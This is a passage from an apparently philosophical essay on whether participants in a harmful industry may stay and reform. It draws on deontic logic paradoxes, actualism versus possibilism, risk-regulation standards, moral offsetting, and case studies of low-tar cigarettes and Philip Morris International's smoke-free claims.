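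They are right that if the firm is going to carry on, it ought to reform. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, for which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example "If you have hurt your friend, you should apologise to her". Nobody infers that we may hurt our friends as long as we apologise, but it is surprisingly hard to say exactly where such an inference goes wrong.

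### Gentle murder

In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published an argument that seems to prove that a murderer ought to commit his murder. The argument belongs to deontic logic, the branch of logic about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Joaquin (2023) sets out the steps in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. Let O(*p*) mean "it ought to be that *p*", *m* mean "Smith murders Jones", and *g* mean "Smith murders Jones gently".

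1. O(not *m*). Smith ought not to murder Jones, because all murder is forbidden.
2. O(if *m*, then *g*). It ought to be that if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently, because a violent murder is worse.
3. If *m*, then O(*g*). From line 2, if Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently.
4. *m*. As a matter of fact, Smith murders Jones.
5. O(*g*). From lines 3 and 4, Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
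6. If *g*, then *m*. Nobody can murder a man gently without murdering him.
7. O(*m*). From lines 5 and 6, Smith ought to murder Jones.

Line 7 contradicts line 1 if nobody can have a duty to do something and also a duty not to do it. The step to line 7 relies on the rule that anyone who ought to do something also ought to do whatever doing it necessarily involves. This rule seems plausible. For example, if I ought to feed the cat and the dog, I ought to feed the cat.

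The same argument would prove that our firm ought to sell solvent. It ought not to sell any, but if it does, it ought to sell the reformed kind. It does sell solvent, so it ought to sell the reformed kind, and it can't do that without selling solvent.

### Which step to reject

Many logicians would stop the argument before line 5. They use a conditional, or "dyadic", notation, in which O(*g*/*m*) means that *g* ought to be the case given *m*. *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (Pummer 2019) describes the standard interpretation, in which we set aside the options that the condition excludes and ask which of the rest are best. If we set aside the options in which Smith spares Jones, the best of the rest are those in which he kills him gently. This compares only murders, and learning that Smith will commit one doesn't allow us to drop the condition and conclude that he simply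 ought to murder Jones gently.

Some conditional logics do allow us to drop the condition in special circumstances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a system by José Carmo and Andrew Jones that distinguishes things that are fixed only because of what people have decided from things that would be fixed whatever they decided. The owners' staying in business is fixed only in the first way, so under this system they would have an "actual" obligation to reform and an "ideal" obligation to close. The encyclopedia objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which obligation should guide people who cannot fulfil both.

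Sinnott-Armstrong (1985), in *A Solution to Forrester's Paradox of Gentle Murder*, rejected the step from line 5 to line 7. His solution concerns the scope of "ought", meaning how much of the sentence it governs. "Smith ought to murder Jones gently" might mean that there ought to be a gentle murder, or that there is going to be a murder and it ought to be gentle. On the second reading, line 5 may well be true, but line 7 doesn't follow, because an act can be gentle without being a murder. Pasek (1992), in *Prescriptive obligation and Forrester's Paradox*, found problems in this solution and proposed an improvement.

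Forrester himself suspected that the rule behind line 7 was at fault. But if we gave it up altogether, we would lose inferences we want to keep. *Forrester's Paradox* (1986) points out that we need a rule of this kind even to infer that someone who ought not to murder also ought not to murder gently.

Philosophers are still proposing solutions. Joaquin thinks Forrester formulated the paradox badly, because "ought" applies to imperatives, such as "Stop", and not to descriptions of what someone does. Line 6 only describes a fact, so on his view it can't help to establish what Smith ought to do. But Joaquin accepts that the command "Go and clean your room" entails "Clean your room". If "Murder Jones gently" entails "Murder Jones" in the same way, as it seems to, the paradox returns.

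The owners ought to reform if they carry on, but none of these solutions allows them to infer from this that they may carry on. They need some other reason, and the only one they have given is that they are not going to close.

### Professor Procrastinate

Actualists think that what a person ought to do now can depend partly on what she would in fact do later, while possibilists think it depends only on what she could do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the dispute famous in 1986 with the example of Professor Procrastinate, which they adapted from Holly Smith. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Procrastinate for comments on a paper before a job interview. If Procrastinate agrees and writes them, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will ask someone less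 helpful and get a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes them, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agreed to, she would not do it.

Actualists say that she ought to decline, because the student would then get a second-rate job instead of none. Possibilists say that she ought to agree, because the best course open to her is to agree and then write the comments.

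The owners' argument has the same structure if closing takes time. Suppose this year they can pay either for the reforms or for preparations to close, such as finding other work for their staff.

| This year | Next year | Deaths a year from then on |
|---|---|---|
| The owners prepare to close | They close, and so does the rival | 0 |
| The owners reform | They carry on | 60 |
| The owners prepare to close | They change their minds and carry on | 100 |

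If the owners are right that they would change their minds, an actualist will compare 60 deaths with 100 and tell them to reform. A possibilist will tell them to prepare to close, because they could then close, and nobody would die if they did. So the owners' argument depends on actualism about their own choices.

Even actualism doesn't help them if they could close today. An actualist asks what would happen if they closed, and nobody would die, even though they are unwilling to close. Smith made a similar point with a driver, Jones, who is behind a slow lorry in a tunnel. It would be best for Jones to stay in her lane and not accelerate, but she is going to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt the traffic. Given that she is changing lanes, it seems she should accelerate, because that would disrupt the traffic less. Given that she isn't accelerating, it seems she should stay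 in her lane. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would hit the lorry. Smith concluded that we should not hold fixed what someone is freely doing now when working out what she ought to do now.

Jackson and Pargetter's own version of actualism does little to excuse the owners either. They thought that a person's obligations depend on which set of options we consider. If we consider only agreeing and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline. If we consider everything she could do over the following weeks, she ought to agree and write the comments. These obligations conflict, but she can avoid violating either, because if she did agree and write the comments, it would no longer be true that she ought to have declined. On this view, the owners ought to reform rather than merely prepare, but they also ought to prepare and then close, which they fail to do if they only reform. Jackson and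 Pargetter had to accept that someone can have a duty to do two things together without a duty to do the first, so they gave up the rule behind line 7 of Forrester's argument.

### Other people's refusal

The safety manager can also say that the firm will never close and that the best she can do is make it safer. But she is talking about the owners' choices rather than her own. Possibilists tell her to do the best she can, and she cannot close the firm. She may therefore treat the owners' refusal as given. The firm could treat its rival's choices in much the same way, and an AI company might treat its competitors' choices this way when it says it is in a race. Her prediction may be wrong, and if she could persuade the owners to close, she should take that into account. But hardly anyone thinks she should choose as if the owners would do the right thing when she knows they won't.

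The difference is less clear inside a group of owners. Suppose ten of them share control of the firm, and each says "we will never close". Each may be making a sound prediction about the other nine, but he can't treat his own vote as a fixed fact, because he decides it. If he votes to close and loses, the firm can still adopt the reforms, so voting to close doesn't sacrifice the 40 lives they would save. If all ten vote against closing because each expects the others to, each has mistaken a decision that is partly his for a fact about other people.

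### Vice and disaster

Critics usually complain that actualism lets people escape duties by having bad characters. On this view, Procrastinate has no duty to help the student because she is the sort of person who would let him down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more disturbing case. A murderer can easily avoid killing anyone today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will freely kill ten people tomorrow, whereas if he kills someone today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill someone today.

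If actualism is right, our firm's owners have an easier duty than more conscientious owners would. They need only reform the firm because they would break a resolution to close it, whereas owners who would keep that resolution have to close. Few of the people living near the plant would accept that the owners' stubbornness reduces their duty.

But possibilists can recommend an act that will lead to disaster. In a version of the Procrastinate example with higher stakes, the student will kill himself if she agrees and fails to write the comments. Possibilists still say that she ought to agree, although she won't write them and he will die. Similarly, they tell our firm's owners to spend the money on preparing to close, even if the owners would then change their minds and 100 people a year would die instead of 60.

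Possibilists reply with conditional obligations. Procrastinate ought to agree and write the comments, but if she isn't going to write them, she ought to decline. The owners ought to prepare and close, but if they aren't going to close, they ought to reform. This duty to reform is conditional in the same way as the duty to murder gently, so possibilists won't let the owners say simply that they ought to reform. Both sides can prefer that the owners reform, but possibilists will add that the owners are still failing in a duty they could fulfil.

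This also affects what other people should tell the owners. It seems that a friend of Procrastinate's should advise her to decline, and actualists take this as evidence that she ought to decline. The possibilist Fred Feldman replied that the best advice isn't always true. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should not tell him to turn right. Likewise, a campaigner who has given up hope of closing our firm can urge it to fit safer valves without conceding that staying in business is permissible.

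Owners who say they would "never" close are probably exaggerating, too. If the chance that they would close after preparing is *q*, preparing leads to an expected 100(1 − *q*) deaths a year, which is below 60 if *q* is more than two in five. Actualists and possibilists usually write as if there were a definite fact about what someone would freely do, but *Probabilism* offers a solution that leaves the future open. Owners estimating *q* can hardly treat it as a fact about somebody else, since they can raise it by deciding to close.

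### What a person can settle now

Many philosophers now prefer a view between the two, called securitism. It holds that we should treat someone's later choices as given only if no resolution she could make now would change them. Suppose Procrastinate would fail to write the comments only because, when she agreed, she would already be planning not to write them. She could secure a better result by sincerely deciding now to agree and write them, so she ought to do that. But if no resolution she could make today would last until the paper arrived, she ought to decline.

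Under securitism, the owners' refusal is a fixed fact only if they can do nothing now to ensure that they close next year. That is rarely true of people who control a company. They could sign a binding agreement with the rival this afternoon, or give a panel of neighbours the legal power to shut the plant. If they can do this and won't, their refusal doesn't count as fixed. Critics object that securitism still excuses people whose characters are so bad that no present decision would hold. Owners who can sign an enforceable contract are seldom in that position, because the contract would bind them even if they later changed their minds.

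Possibilists find it harder to explain why the owners should bind themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Apathetic Andy, who could play video games tonight and still give money to charity tomorrow. But if he plays tonight, he will actually spend the money on more games, whereas if he reads the philosopher Peter Singer, he will give it away. Possibilism permits him to play because he could still give the money away tomorrow. It would also permit the owners to prepare without signing anything, because they could still close.

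Michael McKinsey proposed that duties come in levels. If someone can press no button, or one of three that kill one, two and three people, and he presses the one that kills three, he fails in three duties. He should have pressed nothing, or failing that the button that kills one, or failing that the button that kills two. If our firm spends the money on preparations and then carries on unreformed, it fails in two duties, to close and to reform. If it reforms, it fails only in the duty to close. This view gives the owners credit for the reforms without implying that they are enough.

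### All or nothing

In 2017, Joe Horton described a problem for the tempting idea that if doing nothing is permissible, doing some good must be permissible too. In Pummer's version of the case, two children are about to die. A passer-by can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing both her arms, or save both children by the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible, because the sacrifice is so great, and so does saving both. But saving only one seems wrong, because she could save the other without sacrificing anything more. Horton noticed that this appears to imply that if she isn't going to save both, she ought to save neither, which is hard to believe.

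Our safety manager could have faced a similar problem before she took the job. Suppose the plant has two leaking tanks, and working with the solvent will ruin her health. She may turn the job down, or take it and repair both tanks. If she takes it and repairs only one, although repairing the other would be no further burden to her, people will die for no good reason. That seems wrong, yet the people near the plant would still be safer than if she had turned the job down.

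Horton's solution is that someone who is willing to give up her arms can't cite losing them as a reason not to save both children. She therefore ought to save both, and if she won't, she ought to save one. Pummer objects that nobody could then go beyond her duty by making a sacrifice for others, since her willingness to make it would make it a duty. He also finds it odd that, on this view, someone acts wrongly if she was willing to help but didn't, yet does nothing wrong if she was never willing. This resembles the complaint that actualism rewards people for their vices.

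Pummer's own solution is a conditional permission: if the passer-by isn't going to save both children, she may save one or neither. He supports this with a case in which someone can save a hundred children only by pressing one of two buttons, each of which would drop her into a pit of burning coals. The second button would also save another child from losing a foot. She would be wrong to press the first button, but it would be absurd to say that if she won't press the second, she ought to let the hundred die.

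If Pummer is right, a safety manager who could easily do more is acting wrongly, but it doesn't follow that she should have stayed away. But her permission to take part has limits. Pummer imagines someone who gives up both arms to save a child's left arm, when the same sacrifice could also have saved another child's life. He suggests that this may be so disrespectful to the second child that it is worse than doing nothing. A manager might be in that position if she stopped the solvent from staining people's houses when the same effort could also have stopped it from killing those people.

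The owners have no similar permission. The passer-by may do nothing because she did not endanger the children and would lose her arms by saving them, whereas the owners sell the solvent that endangers their neighbours. As long as the rival is willing to close, the owners ought to close too. If they are not going to close, they ought to adopt the reforms that would lead to the fewest deaths, but they will still be doing wrong.

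## How much reduction is enough

Suppose the rival withdraws its offer to close, so that 80 people a year will again die if our firm leaves. Our firm stays and reforms, and 60 people a year die. Companies, scientists and regulators use at least six standards to decide whether someone in this position has done enough, and our firm meets only some of them.

| Standard | Does our firm meet it with 60 deaths a year? |
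|---|---|
| Less harm than before | Yes, because 100 people died before |
| Less harm than if the firm left | Yes, because 80 people would die |
| Every reduction that is reasonably practicable | Only if any further precaution would cost far too much |
| Replacement, reduction and refinement | Not if a harmless substitute would do the same job |
| A fixed ceiling on risk | Yes, if we use the British limit for the public |
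| No harm beyond what people have accepted or are owed | Not unless the neighbours have agreed |

### Comparing with the past or with leaving

Companies such as Philip Morris International often compare the harm they do now with the harm they did before. Outsiders can check this comparison because past deaths are on record. But if a firm only has to do less harm than before, our firm would meet the standard with 99 deaths a year, even though only 80 people would die if it left. The standard is also easiest to meet for a firm with a terrible record.

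Australian coal companies prefer to compare a new mine with what would happen without it. They argue, "If we don't mine it, someone else will." Fulcher and O'Shaughnessy report in *Market substitution, climate change and coal royalty revenue in Queensland and NSW* that the Queensland Land Court accepted this argument in a series of cases until very recently, while courts in New South Wales and the United States rejected it. The comparison is useful because it rules out staying when staying makes things worse. But our firm would pass with 79 deaths a year, even if it could cheaply reduce them to 60. And if the rival were so careless that 500 people would die without our firm, it would pass with 499 deaths.

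### What is reasonably practicable

British courts ask how much more an employer could do. The leading case is Edwards v National Coal Board (1949). Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable* recounts that a miner died when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him, and that the Board told the court it would have cost too much to shore the roadway up. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may omit a precaution only if he can show that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

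Suppose a better valve would cost our firm £12 million a year and save four lives a year, and that we value preventing a death at £2 million (these figures are invented). The valve would cost 1.5 times what it is worth, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But that is hardly a gross disproportion, so the firm would probably have to fit it. The firm could leave out a system that cost £200 million a year and saved one life a year, because the cost would be a hundred times the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces workplace safety law in Britain, gives its inspectors no fixed ratio but tells them that the greater the risk, the more a firm should spend on reducing it.

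Under HSE's guidance, a firm also can't skip a precaution because it lacks the money, or assume that a practice is safe enough because the whole industry follows it. If several options pass the court's test, the firm must choose the one that leaves the least risk.

However, the inspectors mostly take the business for granted. If a dangerous design belongs to the "very essence or ethos of the business", they can't reject it to stop the business, and can only ask how to make the design safer. So our firm may carry on if it has taken every precaution that isn't grossly disproportionate, even if 60 people still die. Much depends on how we describe what the firm does. If its business is selling this particular solvent, it needs better drums, but if its business is selling grease remover, it may have to switch to a harmless one. HSE thinks most businesses have several ways of achieving their purpose.

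Some people think the test is already too demanding. Nuclear Engineering International quotes British critics who say that in the nuclear industry it "sometimes functions as a ratchet", forcing companies to keep reducing risks that are already negligible. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, not the regulators, should decide how much risk is tolerable. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that ministers plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation. However, Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that some clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September. The critics may be right about tiny doses of radiation, but their complaint is about negligible risks, so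 it doesn't help a firm whose product kills 60 people a year.

### Replacement, reduction and refinement

In *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique* (1959), William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three ways of making animal experiments more humane. Researchers should replace animals with material that cannot feel, such as cell cultures. They should reduce the number of animals they use, for example by removing unwanted variation so that a smaller experiment gives an equally precise result. And they should refine their procedures so that the remaining animals suffer less. Hubrecht and Carter say in *The 3Rs and Humane Experimental Technique* (2019) that people worldwide now use these principles as an ethical framework for laboratory animal welfare.

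Our firm could apply them by offering a harmless substitute, helping customers use less solvent for each job, and making the solvent less poisonous. An advantage of this standard is that it starts with whether anyone needs the harmful thing at all. British rules on hazardous substances follow a similar order. An employer should first try to avoid the substance or use a safer one, then contain it, and hand out protective equipment only if neither is reasonably practicable.

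But Russell and Burch did not say how many experiments there should be. As *Replacement, reduction and refinement* (2002) puts it, they proposed what to do "if animals were to be used". A laboratory could halve the number of animals in each experiment but run three times as many experiments, and so use more animals than before.

### Safer products, but more of them

The same thing can happen to our firm if it halves the number of deaths per drum of solvent and the safer product is so popular that sales triple. Total harm is the harm per drum multiplied by the number of drums, so it would rise by a factor of ½ × 3, or 1.5. The firm's own solvent would go from killing 33 people a year to killing about 50, even though the firm could truthfully advertise it as twice as safe. In general, if harm per unit falls by a fraction *r*, total harm falls only if sales grow by a factor of less than 1/(1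 − *r*). If a firm halves the harm per unit, for example, doubling its sales brings total harm back to its original level.

The total also depends on who buys the extra drums. If the buyers include all the rival's customers and the rival closes, deaths fall from 60 to about 50. But if the rival keeps its customers and its solvent goes on killing 27 people, deaths rise to about 77. Even then, if 80 people would still die without our firm, it could claim that staying does less harm than leaving.

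Rare disasters call for a different calculation. Suppose a company releases a product that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. It then improves its testing and gets the chance down to 0.5 per cent per product, but releases four products instead of one. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995 × 0.995) = 0.0199,

or about 2 per cent. Each product is twice as safe as the old one, but the public is in about twice as much danger. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the company would have to reduce the chance for each product to about 0.25 per cent. If it released four products a year for ten years at 0.5 per cent each, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18 per cent.

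The risks may not be independent. If all four products share a flaw, so that either all fail or none does, the chance of disaster is only 0.5 per cent, though the disaster may be worse. A company that uses this defence should have evidence that its products would fail together.

HSE tells firms to consider the "full picture" and not to assess hazards in isolation or in "a slice of time". Our firm should therefore report its total deaths as well as its deaths per drum, and the company with four products should report their combined risk.

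### A ceiling on risk

A company could pass most of these tests while exposing people to an enormous risk, as long as the risk used to be greater, its competitors were worse and further precautions were too expensive. To prevent this, some regulators set a limit on risk that applies however great the benefit. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA) gives the example of radiation workers, who may receive at most 20 millisieverts a year.

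HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) holds that some risks are "not tolerable whatever the benefits". It suggests a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker's risk of death and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It treats a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, it expects firms to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For an accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people, it proposes a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. If the company's four products could each cause a disaster on that scale and it released them all in one year, their combined risk of 2 per cent would be about a hundred times that limit. HSE cautions that the limit may not suit very different kinds of risk, but the company would still have to justify exceeding it by so much.

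Our firm does much better, since each of its million neighbours has a risk of 60 in a million and the limit is 100 in a million. Even before the reforms, when 100 people died, the trade was exactly at the limit. HSE says that its limits "rarely bite", partly because most industries do much better than the limits require.

A limit on each person's risk also does not limit the number of deaths. If the firms exposed ten million people to the same risk, 600 would die each year and nobody would be over the limit. A regulator also should not apply the limit to one firm at a time. Our firm's solvent imposes a risk of 33 in a million, so three such firms could operate side by side and the neighbours would be just within the limit. A fourth would put them over it, even though each firm was well below the limit by itself.

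After the European Union lowered its limit for asbestos in workplace air, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviewed the British limit and decided to keep it at 0.1 fibres per millilitre. In *Asbestos control limit review published* (May 2026), HSE explains that employers must already reduce exposure as far as is reasonably practicable, even below the limit, and that a lower limit would be expensive and hard to measure without clearly improving anyone's health. This argument is reasonable if inspectors enforce the duty to reduce exposure below the limit. If they don't, the limit will be workers' only protection and should be lower.

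### What people have accepted or are owed

If consent is the standard, our firm has not done enough, because its neighbours never agreed to a risk of 60 in a million. HSE's limits are no substitute for their agreement, because HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when society as a whole is willing to live with it for the benefits, and acknowledges that some of the people at risk may not accept it. RoSPA adds that people may judge a precaution differently from the firm that endangers them, particularly if they gain nothing from the firm's activities.

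Consent is worth less if the firm controls the choices. If our firm asks its neighbours whether they would like 60 deaths or 80, they will choose 60. But they might have chosen a harmless substitute, or a campaign to close both firms, if the firm had mentioned either. People may also accept a danger because they don't understand it or can't afford to move away.

It is harder to say what the firm owes to neighbours who refuse. Contractualists look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) thinks that what they should say about people severely harmed by a risky activity that benefits society depends on their version of contractualism. Some consider each person's complaint beforehand, when every neighbour has only a small chance of dying. Others consider the complaints of the people who are actually harmed,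 and someone who has died has a much stronger complaint than someone who ran a small risk. If the second group is right, the firm may owe a great deal to the families of the dead even if most neighbours wanted it to stay.

These standards work best together. Our firm should keep the combined risk from both firms below a ceiling. Even below that ceiling, it should do everything reasonably practicable to reduce harm, starting with a substitute. It should not let higher sales increase the total harm it does, and it should let its neighbours choose among all the realistic options, including closure. If it has a workable substitute that it doesn't sell, or has never consulted anyone, 60 deaths a year is not good enough.

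### The nonworseness claim

Two arguments would let our firm reduce the harm by less. One of them starts with a factory owner in a poor country who offers $3 a day to people who would otherwise earn $2. He could easily pay $5, and many people would say that he exploits his workers. But if he had built no factory, hardly anyone would have accused him of wronging them. If they would rather have the job, how can hiring them be worse than leaving them alone?

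The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called the principle behind this puzzle the nonworseness claim, though he did not accept it. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* discusses a version in which, if you have a right not to deal with someone and dealing with them leaves them no worse off, then doing so can't be morally worse than not doing so, even if the terms are unfair.

One can accept the claim and still criticise the factory owner. As Bleeding Heart Libertarians points out, perhaps we should conclude that neglecting poor people is worse than we thought, not that exploiting them is better. One can also reject the claim by comparing the owner to the passer-by who gives up her arms to save one child when she could have saved two. Doing nothing may be permissible for both of them, but it doesn't follow that they may help as little as they like once they get involved. *Exploitation's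 Grounding Problem*, by contrast, argues that the worker's consent is valid in many typical cases of exploitation, so the deal may not be wrong at all.

Our firm could argue similarly that it has a right to leave the market, that 80 people would die if it did, and that staying and letting 79 die therefore can't be worse. If this argument worked, the firm would be permitted to refuse cheap precautions that would save another 19 people.

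But the worker knows what the job pays and can turn it down. If he takes it, he gets both the low wage and the benefit of having a job. Our firm makes its deals with its customers, but the fumes harm neighbours who have no part in those deals. People who defend the nonworseness claim usually restrict it to voluntary deals that don't harm third parties, so it doesn't cover these sales. The firm might reply that its neighbours benefit too, since each one's risk falls from 80 in a million to 79. But they haven't agreed to anything, and nobody who understood the options would agree to 79 deaths when the firm could cheaply cut them to 60. The firm also kills some people who would have lived if it had left, whereas every worker in the factory is better off than he would have been without it.

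### Moral offsetting

Our firm might also try to make up for its solvent by doing good elsewhere. Suppose it buys mosquito nets that save 40 people a year in another country. Its solvent kills 33 people a year, so the firm could claim to save seven lives a year on balance, even if it had no rival.

People reason like this about smaller harms. Slate Star Codex's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) describes an environmentalist who wants a holiday in Europe and can pay about $70 to clean up more carbon than her flight releases. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* imagines Jeff, who avoided meat for the sake of animals until he worked out that giving an extra $200 a year to animal charities would prevent as much harm as his eating meat would cause. He now gives the money and eats meat. Vacchablogga's *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019) warns against treating these two cases alike. The traveller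 more or less undoes what she did if she takes as much carbon out of the air as she put in, whereas Jeff's donation does nothing for the animals he eats.

Barry and Cullity (2021) ask whether someone can make a risky act permissible by also reducing risk by the same amount. As Berkey explains in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks* (2024), they think she often can if she "sequesters", for example by removing carbon from the air, but usually can't if she "forestalls", for example by preventing someone else's emissions. Berkey is sceptical of this distinction. If it is sound, our firm's main defence probably fails, because killing 33 people so that its rival kills 53 fewer looks like forestalling. The firm would be sequestering only if it captured its own fumes before anyone breathed them.

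Still, that defence is much better than the mosquito nets. Staying makes the firm's own neighbours safer, and the nets don't.

Carbon offsets raise a similar worry. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey reports Orri Stefánsson's objection that offsetting our emissions won't reduce the risk for the people those emissions endanger. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, reply that changing who gets hurt is different from worsening anybody's prospects. If I release a tonne of carbon and remove a tonne, different people may die in storms as a result, but nobody need have faced a higher risk beforehand. Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, agrees that offsets probably shift harm from some people to others, but thinks this need not be unjust and that we can't avoid shifting harm anyway.

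Neither reply would justify the nets. If our firm had no rival, it would raise each neighbour's risk from zero to 33 in a million to make money, and then improve the prospects of people its solvent never endangered. Everyone could see in advance who would gain and who would lose.

Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, denies that emitting and offsetting has the same net result as not emitting. He also denies that the net result is what matters morally, and he seems right about this, at least in serious cases. If only the net result mattered, a rich man could offset a murder by giving enough money to a hospital. Someone who thinks we may offset a flight but not a murder has to say where the limit is, and it is hard to find a point at which we may offset one wrong but not a very slightly worse one.

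An exchange is easier to justify when the same person bears the harm, receives the benefit and agrees to both. If I break your window, I can't make it up to you by mending a stranger's, but you might let me remove an old window if I promised to put in a better one. Our firm could pay for a clinic near the plant that lowered every neighbour's yearly risk of death by 100 in a million, which is more than the solvent adds. The firm would still have to ask the neighbours whether they accepted the exchange, and they might reply that it could afford both the clinic and a safer solvent.

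## Whether reform by participants has reduced harm in past cases

The solvent example includes the assumption that reform saves 20 lives a year. Past cases can show whether participants who stayed and made reforms reduced the harm, but they rarely show what would have happened if those participants had left.

### Low-tar cigarettes

In the 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and produced cancers in mice by painting tobacco tar on their backs. Manufacturers responded by adding filters and lowering the tar in their cigarettes. Public health authorities encouraged them, reasoning that less tar should mean less cancer. The machine-measured tar yield of American cigarettes fell by more than 60 per cent over about fifty years. The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) examines whether smokers benefited.

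The machine takes a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute, but people smoke for nicotine and adjust their puffing until they get enough. Smokers who switched to weaker cigarettes took bigger or more frequent puffs, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes. Because smoke contains tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, they took in their usual dose of tar as well. Manufacturers had foreseen this and put ventilation holes in the filters where the machine left them open but smokers' lips or fingers could easily cover them. The Institute concluded that compensation appeared to be complete among people who changed brands on their own.

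The evidence on disease was mixed. Many studies found less lung cancer among smokers of low-tar or filtered cigarettes than among other smokers, but lung cancer deaths did not fall as these findings implied they should. The American Cancer Society also ran two large studies more than 20 years apart. Smokers in the later study used cigarettes with far less machine-measured tar, yet their risk of lung cancer was higher, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long they had smoked. To explain the conflict, the Institute suggested that people who choose low-tar brands tend to worry about their health, so more of them may later quit. It also suggested that if people smoke more cigarettes a day after switching to low-tar brands, a study that compares only people who smoke the same number will miss part of the harm.

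The Institute found no benefit to public health from fifty years of changes in cigarette design. This does not prove that there was none, because no study had randomly assigned smokers to brands and followed them for decades, and the Institute placed the burden of proof on those who claimed a benefit. But low-tar cigarettes may well have done harm, because many smokers switched to them instead of quitting, and manufacturers marketed them to people who were thinking of quitting.

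A less deadly cigarette may have been possible. Tobacco companies' own papers describe filters that removed particular poisons and catalysts that reduced the carcinogens in smoke. No company developed these into a product with a proven benefit. A company could not have advertised one cigarette as safer without admitting that its others were dangerous, and the industry was still denying that smoking caused any disease.

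In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the main American tobacco companies had falsely marketed low-tar cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* held them liable under racketeering law, banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", and required them to publish corrections. Kessler also found that the companies knew smokers used low-tar claims as an excuse for not quitting, according to *Judge Kessler's Findings* by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, whose action fund was a party to the case. Philip Morris USA said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. An appeals court affirmed the relevant parts in 2009, according to the legal database vLex.

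These companies were deceiving their customers, so we can learn little from their failure about what a sincere reformer could achieve. But the health authorities were sincere and made the same mistake, because they relied on a machine's measurements to estimate what smokers inhaled.

### A company that says it is leaving smoking

Philip Morris International, which separated from the parent of Philip Morris USA in 2008, is a more recent test. In its results for 2025, Philip Morris International (2026) estimated that more than 43 million adults used its smoke-free products. Its chief executive had forecast that at least 40 million would switch by then. These products had grown from 4 to 23 per cent of its sales volume and brought in 41.5 per cent of its revenue.

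The figure of 43 million users is weaker evidence of success than it appears, because some people use smoke-free products and still smoke cigarettes. It also includes people who use the company's nicotine pouches in the United States, where it sells no cigarettes.

Cigarette sales are a better test. According to *Analysis of Philip Morris International’s ‘aspirational’ target for its 2025 cigarette shipments*, the company announced in 2020 that it aimed to ship fewer than 550 billion cigarettes in 2025, down 22 per cent from 707 billion in 2019. It shipped 607.4 billion, a fall of 14 per cent. Shipments had been falling for years before 2020, and the company would easily have met the target if that trend had continued, but the decline slowed sharply after the announcement.

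Philip Morris International's cigarette shipments fell by only 1.5 per cent in 2025, a rate at which they would take about 46 years to halve. Higher prices more than made up for the lost sales, so revenue from cigarettes and other smoked products rose by 2.5 per cent. The company expected cigarette shipments to fall by about 3 per cent in 2026, but even at that rate they would take about 23 years to halve. For the third quarter of 2026, it reported that revenue had grown by 6.4 per cent for smoked products and 4.1 per cent for smoke-free ones, and its chief executive praised the "exceptional results of our combustible business".

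Edwards and Hoek (2026), in *PMI's 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk 'smoke-free world' rhetoric*, argue that PMI's cigarette shipments in 2025 cast doubt on the company's claim to be transforming itself. In 2018, a foundation that the company had set up launched an index to track how far tobacco firms were changing. Edwards and Hoek note that one of the index's core measures was whether firms were phasing out their most dangerous products.

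Japan provides better evidence for the company. *Recent Trends in Cigarette and HTP Use in Japan*, a review of 25 studies, reports that cigarette sales and use fell rapidly as heated tobacco spread. The decline in cigarette use slowed after 2018, and online surveys found that many people used both products and relatively few stopped smoking. So a substitute probably can displace cigarettes on a large scale. However, researchers cannot observe what would have happened in Japan without heated tobacco, and the long-term effects on health will take decades to appear.

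These figures don't show what would have happened if the company had left the cigarette business. Rivals might have sold most of the 607 billion cigarettes instead. But the company could have sold fewer than it did, so even if it was right to stay, it has not shown that it reduced the harm as much as it could.

### Slavery in the British West Indies

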